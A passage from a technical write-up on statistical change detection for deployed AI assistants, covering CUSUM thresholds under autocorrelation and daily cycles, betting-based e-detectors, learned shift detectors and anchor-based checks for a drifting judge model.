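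A few large clients can also send most of the requests. For one Alibaba model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of them. Over the 48 hours that Xiang and colleagues examined, the largest clients were fairly stable except in how much they sent. As their shares of the traffic rose and fell, the overall averages changed. In some workloads, the average prompt was up to 1.63 times as long at one time of day as at another. A refusal rate can change in the same way. Suppose one client has a refusal rate of 5% and sends 10% of the assistant's requests by day but 40% at night, while everyone else's rate is 1.5%. The overall rate rises from 1.85% to 2.9% every night, even though the model and each client's refusal rate stay the same.

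Demand usually varies with the time of day. In *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026), students used the tutor least between 2 and 5 a.m. and most around 11 a.m. But *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found no pronounced daily cycle in volume across 1.48 billion requests to a global marketplace, probably because its customers live in many time zones.

Changes in volume alone do little harm, because CUSUM counts requests rather than hours. A busy hour with the usual 2% of refusals only makes the monitor run faster. The mix of topics matters more. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classified 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. On desktop computers, work was the leading topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends, and religion and philosophy rose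 in the ranking late at night. Models refuse some topics more than others, so refusal rates probably follow daily and weekly cycles too.

Other changes take months. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people. The share of conversations in which the user took up at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, so the model's answers increasingly shaped the next prompt. A trend in the totals doesn't prove that individuals have changed, though. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) attributes such trends among Bing Copilot users to differences between people who started at different times. The models change as well. In the year that Nixon and colleagues covered, newer models displaced the early leaders, and the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than a hundred. A baseline from the start of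 that year would have been badly out of date by the end, even if nothing had broken.

### Autocorrelation shortens the average run length

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own past. In the simplest model, called first-order autocorrelation, each score has correlation φ with the previous score, φ² with the one before that, and so on. Nguyen, Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart*, use the resulting formula for the variance of the mean of n such scores:

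(σ²/n) × (1 + (2/n) × Σ (n − k) φ^k), summed from k = 1 to n − 1

The mean of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. If the scores instead follow a first-order autoregressive model with coefficient φ, this variance is multiplied by a factor that approaches (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) for large n, which is 1.86 at φ = 0.3. CUSUM's average downward drift in normal traffic stays the same, but the random swings that cause false alarms grow.

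Dependence between scores affects the ARL through the tilt exponent ω, the positive number for which the average of exp(ω × sum of increments) neither grows nor shrinks exponentially as the sum gets longer. For a normal score with slack k and variance inflation v, this average behaves like exp(n × (−ωk + ω²v/2)) over n observations, so ω = 2k/v. Autocorrelation therefore multiplies ω by (1 − φ)/(1 + φ), or 0.54 at φ = 0.3. With a log-likelihood-ratio threshold of b = 11.5, e^(ωb) falls from about 99,000 to 490, a factor of 200.

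That calculation gives the exact ω only if the scores are normally distributed, and refusals are not. A better model lets the chance of a refusal depend on whether the assistant refused the previous request. With φ = 0.3 and an overall rate of 2%, the chance is 1.4% after an answered request and 31.4% after a refusal, and ω is 0.49. The table gives approximate ARLs for the monitor tuned to a rise from 2% to 4%.

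| φ | ω | ARL at b = 6.2 | ARL at b = 11.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 requests (10 days) | 20 million (5.5 years) |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 35,000 (3.5 days) | 2.2 million (7 months) |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 8,400 (20 hours) | 130,000 (13 days) |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 3,200 (8 hours) | 21,000 (2 days) |

At φ = 0.3, the average run length at the higher threshold falls by a factor of about 150, close to the rough estimate of 200. This threshold still meets the ten-day target, but only because the simple bound set it much higher than this score needed for independent requests. The threshold that exactly met the target for independent requests now gives a false alarm nearly every day.

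*Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) cites several case studies in which charts designed for independent data led to "seriously misleading conclusions" on autocorrelated data. Raising the threshold restores the ARL but slows detection. At φ = 0.3, a ten-day ARL for the assistant requires a threshold of about 11.0, and detecting the doubled refusal rate then takes about 1,200 requests instead of 690. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that a Shewhart chart, with limits set to give an ARL of 200 in both cases, detected shifts more slowly at φ = 0.7 than at 0.1.

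First-order autocorrelation is a poor description of interleaved conversations, whose links skip over other users' requests. Suppose that any two requests in the same conversation have correlation r, and that different conversations are independent. Over periods much longer than a conversation, the variance inflation is

1 + r × (average of m² / average of m − 1)

where m is the number of requests in a conversation. If every conversation had exactly six requests, a correlation of only 0.05 would give 1.25, which is harmless enough. In the data of Karnam and colleagues, conversations averaged 6.0 turns, but the standard deviation was 17.8. The same correlation then gives an inflation of 3.9, as much as first-order autocorrelation with φ = 0.59. A few very long conversations cause nearly all of it. Some of those run for days, so part of the effect would be too slow to matter to a monitor that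 detects changes within hours.

An operator can estimate the inflation without choosing a model. The operator splits normal traffic into blocks of 1,000 requests, counts the refusals in each, and divides the variance of the counts by 19.6, the variance for independent requests at a 2% refusal rate. A ratio near 1 means the ordinary threshold is safe. A ratio of 2 means ω is roughly half the textbook value. A daily cycle also raises the ratio, so it is best to remove the cycle first.

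### A daily cycle can turn the drift positive

The monitor tuned to 4% drifts down only while the refusal rate is below 2.9%. Suppose the assistant's normal rate is 1.6% for twenty hours a day and 4% for four hours every evening, when people ask riskier questions. The daily average is exactly 2%. If traffic is even throughout the day, about 1,670 requests arrive during those four hours. Each adds 0.0079 nats on average, for a total of 13, which is enough to pass either threshold in the table. At b = 6.2, the team would get about two false alarms every evening.

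A gentler cycle still causes more false alarms. If the rate is 1.5% for half the day and 2.5% for the other half, the drift is never positive. But at 2.5% this monitor alarms after about 9,100 requests on average, and 5,000 such requests arrive each day, so false alarms come roughly every two days instead of every ten. The hours at 1.5% cannot offset this increase because they would have had few false alarms even without the cycle.

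### Putting the past into the increment

The most complete remedy is to compare each observation with what the recent past predicts. The increment becomes the logarithm of the observation's conditional probability after the change, divided by its conditional probability before. Let p_t be the predicted chance of a normal refusal for request t, given the hour, the client and the conversation so far. To watch for a doubling, the monitor adds

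ln 2 for a refusal, and ln((1 − 2p_t)/(1 − p_t)) for any other response

An answered request subtracts 0.010 from the CUSUM when p_t is 1%, and 0.043 in the risky evening hours, when p_t is 4%. The drift in normal traffic stays negative. If the predictions are right, the likelihood ratio averages 1 given the past, so the ARL is still guaranteed to be at least e^b despite the dependence and the daily cycle.

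For normal scores with first-order autocorrelation, this amounts to charting forecast errors, which statisticians call residuals. Polunchenko and Raghavan write each observation as a constant plus φ times the previous observation plus independent noise. If only the constant changes, from m0 to m1, and the noise has variance 1, the log-likelihood ratio is

(m1 − m0) × (x_n − φx_{n−1} − (m0 + m1)/2)

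This is the ordinary formula for independent data, applied to the residual x_n − φx_{n−1}. They conclude that the correlation is then "completely irrelevant". That is true for a given shift in the constant, but operators usually care about a shift in the level of the score. A forecast based on the previous score absorbs part of a level shift, so after the first observation the residual shifts by only (1 − φ) times the level shift. Allowing for the noise, the evidence per observation is multiplied by the same factor as before, 0.54 at φ = 0.3. If the judge model's grades had this autocorrelation, a one-point fall would give 0.067 nats of evidence per grade instead of 0.125.

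Charting residuals therefore restores the false alarm rate but not the detection speed. In the model where refusals follow refusals with φ = 0.3, a refusal right after another adds only 0.044 nats, because the first made the second more likely. The average evidence per request after the doubling drops from 0.0079 to 0.0053 nats. With the right threshold, the conditional CUSUM detects the change after about 970 requests, compared with 1,200 for the ordinary CUSUM with a raised threshold. Most of the remaining gap to 690 is due to dependent data containing less information.

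A conditional monitor can also detect changes that don't affect the average. For example, a bug could make the assistant more likely to refuse again after one refusal, while the overall refusal rate stayed at 2%. Polunchenko and Raghavan study changes in the correlation itself and find that, for a given ARL, one new value of the correlation is hardest to detect.

This approach depends on the forecasting model. Quality engineers usually fit an autoregression, which predicts each value from the last few. Chatterjee and Qiu did this for measurements from aluminium smelting before applying their bootstrap thresholds. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) tests a two-sided CUSUM on one-step forecast errors with φ from −0.95 to 0.95, using 20,000 simulations. In such simulations the model is correct by construction, but for chat traffic the operator has to estimate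 p_t, and an error in that estimate acts like the baseline errors that quickly shorten the ARL.

### Separate baselines by hour or client

A simpler forecast uses only the calendar. The team could estimate a refusal rate for each of the 168 hours of the week, but each hour supplies only about 420 requests a week. Estimating a rate to within 0.14 percentage points takes 10,000 requests, so the team would need 24 weeks of normal traffic. By then the users and perhaps the model would have changed. Fitting a smooth daily curve plus a weekend adjustment needs far less data because it pools requests from neighbouring hours, but it blurs sudden changes such as the start of the working day.

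Separate baselines for each client look more promising where a few clients dominate. If 29 clients send 90% of the requests, 29 baseline rates plus one for everyone else would account for most of the variation caused by changes in clients' shares of traffic. But the stability that Xiang and colleagues observed lasted only two days, and a client can launch a new product at any time. An alarm would then reflect a real change in the data but be of no use to the team that runs the model.

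### Batches, replayed days and p-values

The operator can try to average over the dependence in batches instead of modelling it. With φ = 0.3, the refusal counts in adjacent batches of 100 requests have a correlation of about 0.003, so CUSUM can treat the batches as independent. The operator must still set the threshold from the actual spread of the batch counts, because dependence within each batch inflates their variance. Each batch takes up to 14 minutes to fill, which can delay an alarm.

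A conversation that lasts for hours can span several batches of 100 requests. Scoring each conversation once would avoid this, but the average conversation in Karnam and colleagues' data lasted 16.6 hours, which is a long time to wait for a score. A compromise is to score only the first response in each conversation, though this misses any fault that appears only in later turns. At six requests per conversation, the assistant has about 1,670 first responses a day. If their refusal rate also doubles from 2% to 4%, CUSUM with a ten-day ARL detects the change after about 470 first responses, or almost seven hours.

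Block resampling simulates the ARL on long runs made by joining whole days drawn at random from stored traffic. This preserves the dependence within each day, including its conversations and its evening peak. But a month of data contains only 30 different days. A bad night that happens on average once in two months has a 60% chance of being missing from that month, and if it is missing, resampling cannot produce it. A single threshold must also be high enough that the ordinary evening peak doesn't set off alarms, which makes the monitor slow to detect problems during the rest of the day.

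An operator who knows nothing about the dependence between tests can fall back on the bound that *Statistical process control via p-values* proves for alarms at the first p-value of α or less:

ARL ≥ 1/(2α) + 1/2

The bound requires only that each p-value be valid on its own. The chance of an alarm within the first m tests is at most mα, however the tests are related, so the chance of no alarm is at least 1 − mα. Adding up the values of 1 − mα, from m = 0 until they reach zero, gives a lower bound on the average number of tests until a false alarm. With one test a day, α = 1/19 guarantees an average of at least ten days between false alarms. If each p-value were also valid given the past, the guaranteed average would be at least 19 days.

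The guarantee holds when p-values depend on each other, but not when dependence between requests makes each p-value wrong. If requests are independent, the assistant's refusal count on a normal day averages 200 with a standard deviation of 14, so a test at the 1/19 level alarms at about 223. At φ = 0.3 the standard deviation is 19, and the count reaches 223 on nearly 12% of normal days. False alarms then come every eight or nine days on average, below the supposed minimum of ten.

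Evidence also accumulates poorly when the method must allow for any form of dependence. The paper shows that twice a weighted average of valid p-values is also a valid p-value, which allows a moving average of recent days. Five days in a row with p = 0.1 then give 0.2, although five independent results of 0.1 would be strong evidence of a change. No rule that is valid under every form of dependence could combine them into anything below 0.1, because the five might be copies of a single result. Some detectors based on betting accumulate evidence under weaker assumptions than independence.

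### Limits that adapt to recent data

When normal behaviour drifts, the operator can keep recalculating the baseline from recent data. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested this on groups of language-model agents that learn from one another. In the main simulation, five agents exchanged answers to 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed from time to time, so agents had to update their memories to stay accurate. The researchers condensed all the agents' responses at each step into one number and monitored it with a Shewhart chart.

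With limits fixed from steps 100 to 300, the number later drifted out of range and the chart alarmed repeatedly, although the agents were only learning. Recalculating the limits from the previous 200 steps removed most of these false alarms. But the recalculated limits also adapt to any lasting change, including a fault. Helm and colleagues prove that once the window contains only data from after a shift, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false alarm rate. They point out that CUSUM has the same weakness if its baseline comes from a moving window, and a change that arrives slowly enough may never trigger an alarm. The proof assumes independent observations with a constant distribution, which they acknowledge doesn't hold even in their own simulations. The limits would adapt to a lasting fault largely regardless of that assumption, because they would eventually be calculated only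 from faulty data.

The window therefore has to be much longer than the detection delay and much shorter than the time over which normal behaviour drifts. For the assistant, a window of one or two weeks fits between a delay of a few hours and a drift that takes months. No window works for the daily cycle. A window short enough to follow the evening peak would cover two or three hours, which is about as long as CUSUM needs to detect a real doubling, so the limits would adapt to the fault as well as the peak. The cycle needs a separate baseline for each hour of the day, while adaptive limits can handle the slow drift. Current traffic should also be compared with a fixed sample from months ago, so that a person can decide whether the accumulated change is acceptable.

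### Conversations with no normal period

All these remedies assume a period of normal operation from which to learn the baseline. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, found a case without one. Three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, each went through 30 dialogues of 100 turns. The user reported changes to a budget, an inventory, a laboratory protocol or a project plan, and each turn asked one question whose answer a program could check exactly. The models answered about 60% of the first five questions correctly, but about 10% of those after the twentieth.

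The dialogues with constant difficulty were meant to supply the normal data for setting thresholds, but accuracy collapsed in those too. In the easy ones, it was between 0.10 and 0.14 over turns 21 to 100, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 when each prompt contained a correct summary of the current state instead of the whole conversation. The decline began at the first turn, so there was no earlier period to use as a baseline. In most configurations, no threshold for the accuracy monitor kept false alarms to 5% of the constant-difficulty dialogues.

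These models are far from the best of 2026, and Şenol reports that even the hardest questions were too easy to test a newer one, Gemma 4 31B. Stronger models may last more turns. The monitoring problem doesn't depend on the exact turn, though, because a CUSUM run on a single conversation has no stable baseline if the score changes steadily from the start.

One answer is to compare conversations at the same turn, using the fifteenth turn of last month's conversations as the baseline for the fifteenth turn of today's, just as one evening can be compared with earlier evenings. Pooling conversations also supplies more data. In Şenol's simulations with a starting accuracy of 0.8, a monitor of one dialogue had an 80% chance of detecting a drop within 33 turns only if accuracy fell by about 0.5. With six dialogues pooled at each turn, a drop of 0.2 was enough, and with 18, a drop of 0.1. Checking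 a pooled monitor's false alarm rate also takes many normal conversations, because even if 12 pass without an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 22%.

Without a baseline for each turn, a change in conversation length can look like a change in the model. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy averaged 0.61 over turns 1 to 5 and 0.25 over turns 6 to 20. If users moved from five-turn conversations to twenty-turn ones, average accuracy would fall from 0.61 to 0.34 even if the model and the difficulty of the questions stayed the same.

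## Thresholds from betting: detectors that need no known distributions

The guarantee that the ARL is at least e^b requires only that the likelihood ratio, given the past, average at most 1 in normal traffic. Many other quantities share this property, and some can be computed without knowing the score's distribution. Statisticians usually describe them as bets.

### A bet against "nothing has changed"

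*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) presents a statistical test as a game. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and tries to discredit a claim, for instance that the judge model's grades still average at least 7 out of 10. Before each grade arrives, the bettor buys tickets that cost 1 each and pay an amount that depends on the grade. A ticket's payoff can never be negative, and its expected value must be at most 1 if the claim is true. The bettor reinvests everything each time, so the payoffs multiply.

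If the claim is true, the bettor's expected wealth is at most 1 whenever the game stops. A wealth sequence with this property is called an e-process. If the claim is true, the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so a large fortune is evidence against the claim.

When the operator knows both distributions, the ticket that makes wealth grow fastest after a change pays the likelihood ratio. For the assistant's refusal marker, this ticket pays 2 for a refusal and 0.980 for any other response. CUSUM's increments are the logarithms of these payoffs.

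A simpler ticket works for any score x between 0 and 1 whose mean is at most m in normal traffic:

payoff = 1 + λ(x − m), with λ between 0 and 1/m

The bet size λ sets how much of the money is at risk, and its upper limit keeps the payoff from going below zero. If the mean is at most m, the average payoff is at most 1, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the claim is that the mean is exactly m, λ can also be negative, down to −1/(1 − m), which is a bet that the mean has fallen below m (Saha and Ramdas, 2026, *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*).

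The judge's grades fit this form after rescaling. Let x be the shortfall from a perfect grade, divided by 10. An average grade of at least 7 means an average shortfall of at most 0.3. With λ = 2, the payoff is

1 + 2(x − 0.3) = 1 + 0.2 × (7 − grade)

A grade of 5 multiplies the stake by 1.4, and a grade of 9 multiplies it by 0.6. Unlike Siegmund's formula, this bet doesn't require normally distributed grades.

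### A new bettor at every observation

A single bettor who starts on the first day has usually lost most of the money by the time something goes wrong, just as a running sum that never resets sinks during normal traffic. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, solve this by letting a new bettor join at every observation with one fresh unit. The monitor can then track either the total wealth of all the bettors or the wealth of the richest one. If everyone places the same bet, each takes one line to update:

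total_n = (1 + total_{n−1}) × payoff

richest_n = max(1, richest_{n−1}) × payoff

Both start at zero. The first line is the Shiryaev-Roberts recursion with a general payoff in place of the likelihood ratio, and the logarithm of the second behaves like CUSUM. The table covers six grades.

| Grade | Payoff | Total wealth | Richest bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.52 | 1.40 |
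| 6 | 1.2 | 4.22 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 8.36 | 2.69 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 5.62 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 11.91 | 2.90 |

After six grades, the bettors have put in a total of six units and now hold 11.9, which is weak evidence that the grades have fallen.

The ARL guarantee comes from comparing the money held with the money brought in. By observation n, the bettors have brought in n units. None of them can expect to gain while the claim is true, so at any stopping time their expected total is at most the expected number of observations so far. Shin and colleagues call any non-negative statistic with this property an e-detector. Now let T be the first time that the statistic M reaches b. Then

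b ≤ E[M_T] ≤ E[T] = ARL

If there is some chance that the alarm never comes, the ARL is infinite, so the bound still holds. The same proof covers the richest bettor's wealth, because it never exceeds the total. Here b is a threshold on the wealth itself, so b = 100,000 corresponds to a CUSUM threshold of ln 100,000 ≈ 11.5.

For a given b, Shin and colleagues recommend the total, because it always raises the alarm at least as early as the richest bettor and has the same guarantee. In their example, the bettors never risk anything, so the total grows by one per observation and reaches b after b observations, while the richest bettor always has one unit and never triggers an alarm.

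For the refusal monitor with b = 100,000, the richest bettor gives an ARL of about 20 million requests and takes about 1,360 requests to detect the doubled refusal rate. The total gives an ARL of about 125,000 requests and detects the change in about 800, compared with 690 for CUSUM with its exact threshold. Using the total is therefore only slightly slower than CUSUM and requires no simulation.

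For the judge, a ten-day ARL is 5,000 grades. If the average grade in normal traffic is exactly 7 given the past, the ARL also has an upper limit. The total is below 5,000 before the grade that triggers the alarm, and no payoff exceeds 2.4, so the ARL lies between 5,000 and about 12,000 grades whatever the distribution of grades. If the grades are roughly normally distributed and the mean falls to 6, the alarm comes after roughly 50 grades. A one-sided CUSUM that uses the normal distribution and the exact threshold for an ARL of 5,000 would take about 44.

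A badly chosen λ slows detection but can't invalidate the guarantee. If λ is too small, the bettors profit slowly from a change, and if it is too large, they lose nearly all their money after a few good grades. Shin and colleagues run several bet sizes side by side and average the results, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. Picking the bet size that did best in hindsight can invalidate the guarantee, as it does for the GLR.

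### What the operator must still know

The bet needs a true upper limit on the mean, and the limit must hold at every observation, given everything that came before.

Shin and colleagues demonstrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed that before a change, the team's chance of winning each game was at most 49%, whatever had happened in earlier games, but could vary below that limit with injuries and form. They also monitored the points difference in each game, assuming only that it never exceeded 80 points and that its average was at most −1 before the change. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team. Setting a threshold by simulation would have been hard because both the average and the spread of the points difference varied from season to season.

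A daily cycle can violate the limit. If the assistant's refusal rate rises from 1.6% to 4% for four hours each evening, as in the earlier example, it exceeds a limit of 2% every evening. Bettors who expect a doubling then multiply their money by about e^13, or 440,000, which is enough to pass b = 100,000. A limit of 4% for the whole day restores the guarantee, but then a doubling from 1.6% to 3.2% outside the evening stays under the limit, and the bettors don't profit from it. A limit that varies by the hour works better, and the guarantee allows this as long as the operator sets each limit before seeing the response.

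Dependence between requests can also violate it, because one refusal can make the next far more likely. Betting removes the assumption about the shape of the distribution, but you still need to predict the normal mean from the recent past.

The limit can come from a requirement instead of an estimate. If a contract says that grades must average at least 7, the team can bet against that requirement being met and needs no calibration set. However, a fall from 8 to 7.2 would not set off the alarm.

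Saha and Ramdas don't use a limit. Their detector runs the full set of bettors against every possible value of the normal mean and uses the smallest total. The true mean is one of these values, so the smallest total can't exceed the total for the true mean, and the ARL guarantee still holds. An alarm indicates that no single mean fits the whole stream. The method needs a stretch of normal data first, because it can't distinguish a change at the very start from no change at all. They assume i.i.d. observations for most of their results, but also derive a detector for a simple form of dependence.

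### Protection against early false alarms

A large ARL can conceal many early false alarms, as Mei objected. Ramdas proved in August 2026 that e-detectors limit them:

P(false alarm by observation t) ≤ t/b

The proof is the same as for the ARL, except that we stop the detector at observation t if it has not raised an alarm by then. The expected value of the statistic when we stop is at most t, and it is at least b times the probability of an alarm by observation t.

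With b = 100,000, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% in the first 1,000 requests and at most 10% in the first day. The 10% limit is close to the 9.5% chance for a monitor with the same ARL that follows the exponential formula. A rule that controls only the ARL can do far worse, as with the coin-toss lottery, which has the same ARL but a 50% chance of a false alarm at the first request.

The limit also holds when the team's watching time depends on the data, with t as the expected watching time. Suppose a team watches each new release for longer if the first hour looks odd, and watches 2,000 requests on average. With b = 100,000, its chance of a false alarm in that time is at most 2%. Ramdas also proves the converse, that any alarm rule that meets this limit for every such watching time is equivalent to an e-detector reaching b.

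Averaging the statistics of rules that control only the ARL is also unsafe. Ramdas's smaller lottery alarms at observation 1 on heads and 7 on tails, and a second lottery can use the same coin the other way round. Suppose each lottery's statistic jumps from 0 to 4 at its alarm, in line with its ARL of 4. One of the two always alarms at the first observation, so the average of their statistics is 2 at that point, and an alarm at level 2 has an ARL of 1 instead of 2. This matters in practice because averaging over bet sizes is the standard way to prepare for a change of unknown size.

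### Betting on ranks

Conformal test martingales avoid the need for a known mean by betting on ranks. The operator chooses a measure of how strange an observation is, such as the distance between a prompt's embedding and the centre of the reference prompts. The detector ranks each new observation by strangeness among all observations so far and converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1. If the data are exchangeable, these numbers are independent and uniformly distributed. Their mean is then one half, so the operator can use the simple bet on a bounded score.

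The bettor has to ignore everything except the ranks. Ramdas and colleagues explain that when a bettor sees the full data, no bet that is fair under every exchangeable distribution can ever make a profit. Using only the ranks makes a profit possible, and Shin and colleagues note that the ARL guarantee still holds under this restriction.

However, real traffic is seldom exchangeable. The operator also normally has to choose the measure of strangeness in advance, and a poor choice can make a change almost impossible to detect.

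### Bets that learn what has changed

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the bettor work out what to look for while the monitor is running. At each step, their method estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to tell the observations before that point from those after it. It then applies the classifier to the next observation. If f is the classifier's output, the total is updated by

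total_n = (1 + total_{n−1}) × (1 + 0.5 × (f(new observation) − average of f over the calibration set))

If the newest data differ from the calibration set, the classifier gives them higher outputs and the total grows. The classifier may use any earlier part of the stream, but it must not use the calibration set, because then the average would no longer be a fair estimate of what is normal.

The researchers compared four versions. The first trained on embeddings, and the second on features that a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, extracted from the embeddings. In the third, the language model GPT-4.1 mini read the past observations and proposed yes-or-no questions, and the classifier used the answers as input. The fourth averaged the embedding and question versions. All used a calibration set of only 30 observations. The fixed monitors were conformal detectors with a measure of strangeness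 chosen in advance.

| Stream | What changed | Fastest learning monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Share mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88% | Questions, then average |
| Bird photographs | Share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% | Average, then questions |
| Bird photographs | Share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95% | Average, then questions |
| Clinical notes drafted by AI | The vendor updated its model | Average and embeddings |

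The researchers created the first three changes by choosing which items to include. On the reviews, the language model soon found the right question, which was whether the review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. It was only slightly slower to detect the change than a monitor given the change's true direction. A fixed monitor built from a written description of the same change was slow, which suggests that knowing what will change isn't enough if the embedding represents the description poorly.

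The clinical notes came from rheumatology visits at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after an update in February 2026. Each observation was the difference between the AI's draft and the note the clinician signed. All the learning monitors were substantially faster than the fixed ones. The questions also helped to explain the alarm, which in one run signalled an improvement. Clinicians removed unnecessary or redundant content from 68% of notes after the update, down from 91% before, and rheumatologists independently reported that the new drafts contained less of it.

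The theory behind the method is weaker than for ordinary e-detectors. Zhou and colleagues prove that the ARL reaches its target as the calibration set grows without limit, assuming that the calibration set and the normal stream are i.i.d. from the same distribution. For small sets, they rely on simulations with 10 to 1,000 calibration observations. The ARL exceeded the target in every setting except the one that combined the smallest set with the longest target, 10,000 observations.

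These averages may hide the problem that Gandy and Kvaløy found with estimated baselines. Suppose the classifier never changes and its output has a standard deviation of 0.22, as in one of the simulations. The average over 30 calibration observations then has a standard error of 0.04. If that average is 0.04 too low, the bettors gain about 2% per observation in normal traffic, and the total typically passes 10,000 after a few hundred observations. If it is 0.04 too high, false alarms almost never happen. Calibration sets with averages that are too high raise the mean run length, which would explain why the simulated ARL was much longer than intended when the classifier never changed. The ARL was closer to the target when the classifier kept learning.

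At a target of 300 observations, a detector with 30 calibration observations had false alarm times similar to those of a detector given the true average. A calibration set of 30 therefore seems reasonable for streams as short as those in the experiments, which had at most 350 observations. For a fixed output and an ARL of 100,000, the calibration set would need tens of thousands of observations, about as many as the refusal rate required.

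The version with questions has another weakness. If the provider silently replaces the language model that answers them, the answers may change while the traffic stays the same. Zhou and colleagues warn that this would invalidate the false alarm guarantee.

### Detecting a changed judge

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tackles this problem for judge models. When a judge's grades fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter. Li uses a fixed set of 200 items, called anchors, that people have already graded. After every few items of ordinary traffic, the current judge grades an anchor chosen at random. The product can't affect the anchors, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones must come from the judge.

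The anchors also have a known, constant normal mean, which ordinary traffic lacks. This mean is the average gap over all 200 anchors when monitoring begins. Random selection keeps the expected gap at this value at every step, regardless of the time of day or what users have just asked, provided that the unchanged judge would give an item the same grade again. The rescaled gap lies between 0 and 1, so the simple bet applies. Li runs one account for each grading criterion in each direction and sizes each bet using the earlier gaps.

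Li compared this method with a rolling z-test and a Page-Hinkley test on the same anchor grades. After every grade, the z-test compared recent gaps with the baseline at the 5% level. The Page-Hinkley threshold was calibrated on 60 separate streams without a change, so that about 10% of such streams would trigger an alarm. Li ran each method on 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items, drawn from a dataset of graded assistant responses, with an anchor at every fifth item. The judge changed at item 300. In one set of streams, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and graded slightly more leniently. In another, the judge model stayed the same but received a stricter prompt. In the last, the change was an artificial drop of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of changes detected, with the median delay in brackets.

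| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | More lenient model | Stricter prompt | Artificial drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% (130 items) | 73% (138 items) | 73% (40 items) |
| Calibrated Page-Hinkley | 8% | 8% (555 items) | 65% (530 items) | 100% (295 items) |
| Betting | 3% | 97% (498 items) | 97% (370 items) | 97% (120 items) |

The z-test's detection rate means little, although the test looks fast. It eventually raised an alarm in every stream, before the change in 16 of the 60 and after it in the other 44, which are the 73% in every column. Some of the alarms after item 300 were probably also due to chance. The Page-Hinkley test detected the more lenient model no more often than it gave false alarms, so it effectively missed that change. A different slack might have helped.

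On a second dataset, of text summaries, the false alarm rates were 67% for the z-test and 3% for both the betting method and Page-Hinkley. The betting method detected 83% of the switches to the more lenient model, while Page-Hinkley detected 40%. Detecting small changes in the judge requires many anchors. With 50 anchors and one grading in every 20 items, the betting method caught the more lenient model in 4 of 60 streams on each dataset.

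To tell a changed judge from a worse product, Li runs a second betting monitor on the product's own grades. If the anchor monitor alarms first, or within a set number of items after the product monitor, the rule is to conclude that the judge has changed. With a window of 300 items, this rule gave the right answer in 110 of 120 streams with the stricter prompt. In half of those streams the product had also become worse, but the rule still attributes the alarm to the judge, because a changed judge can't be trusted to measure the product. When anchors were too sparse, the product monitor reacted to the changed judge long before the anchor monitor did. In one such test, with the artificial drop, the rule attributed 48 of 60 changes in the judge to the product.

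Unlike the ARL, Li's guarantee limits the probability that the anchor monitor ever gives a false alarm to 10%, however long it runs. The monitor has ten accounts, one for each of two directions on each of five grading criteria. Each account starts with one unit, and any account that reaches 100 triggers the alarm. No new bettors join later, so any accounts that lose money during months of normal operation must win it back before they can signal a change. Li's experiments hardly test this weakness, because the judge changed after only 60 anchor grades.

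A team that prefers an ARL can start a new bettor in each account at every anchor grade, average the ten totals, and raise an alarm when the average reaches b. The ARL is then at least b anchor grades. With an anchor at every fifth item, b = 20,000 gives at least 100,000 items between false alarms on average.

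## What an alarm says about harm: choosing the monitored score

Even with a perfect threshold, a correct alarm shows only that the distribution of the monitored score has changed. The change may harm nobody, and a model can get much worse without the score changing. How often either happens depends on which score the operator monitors.

### Harmless shifts and hidden failures

Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, tested a shift that changes the data but not the classifier's accuracy. The classifier sorts numbers into two classes and gets 95% of each class right. The classes are equally common at first, then one gradually grows to 90% of the data. An alarm from a monitor of the inputs would be correct, since the inputs have changed, but accuracy stays at 95% because the classifier is equally good at both classes. If it got 99% of one class right and 91% of the other,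 the same shift would move accuracy from 95% to 98.2% or 91.8%, depending on which class grew. The inputs alone therefore don't show whether such a shift is harmful.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case. It studies decision models, which are language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the departments that could handle a support ticket. Removing the correct option from the list made every answer wrong, although the text of each item stayed the same. A monitor that scores the text's embedding can't detect this failure because its score doesn't depend on the options.

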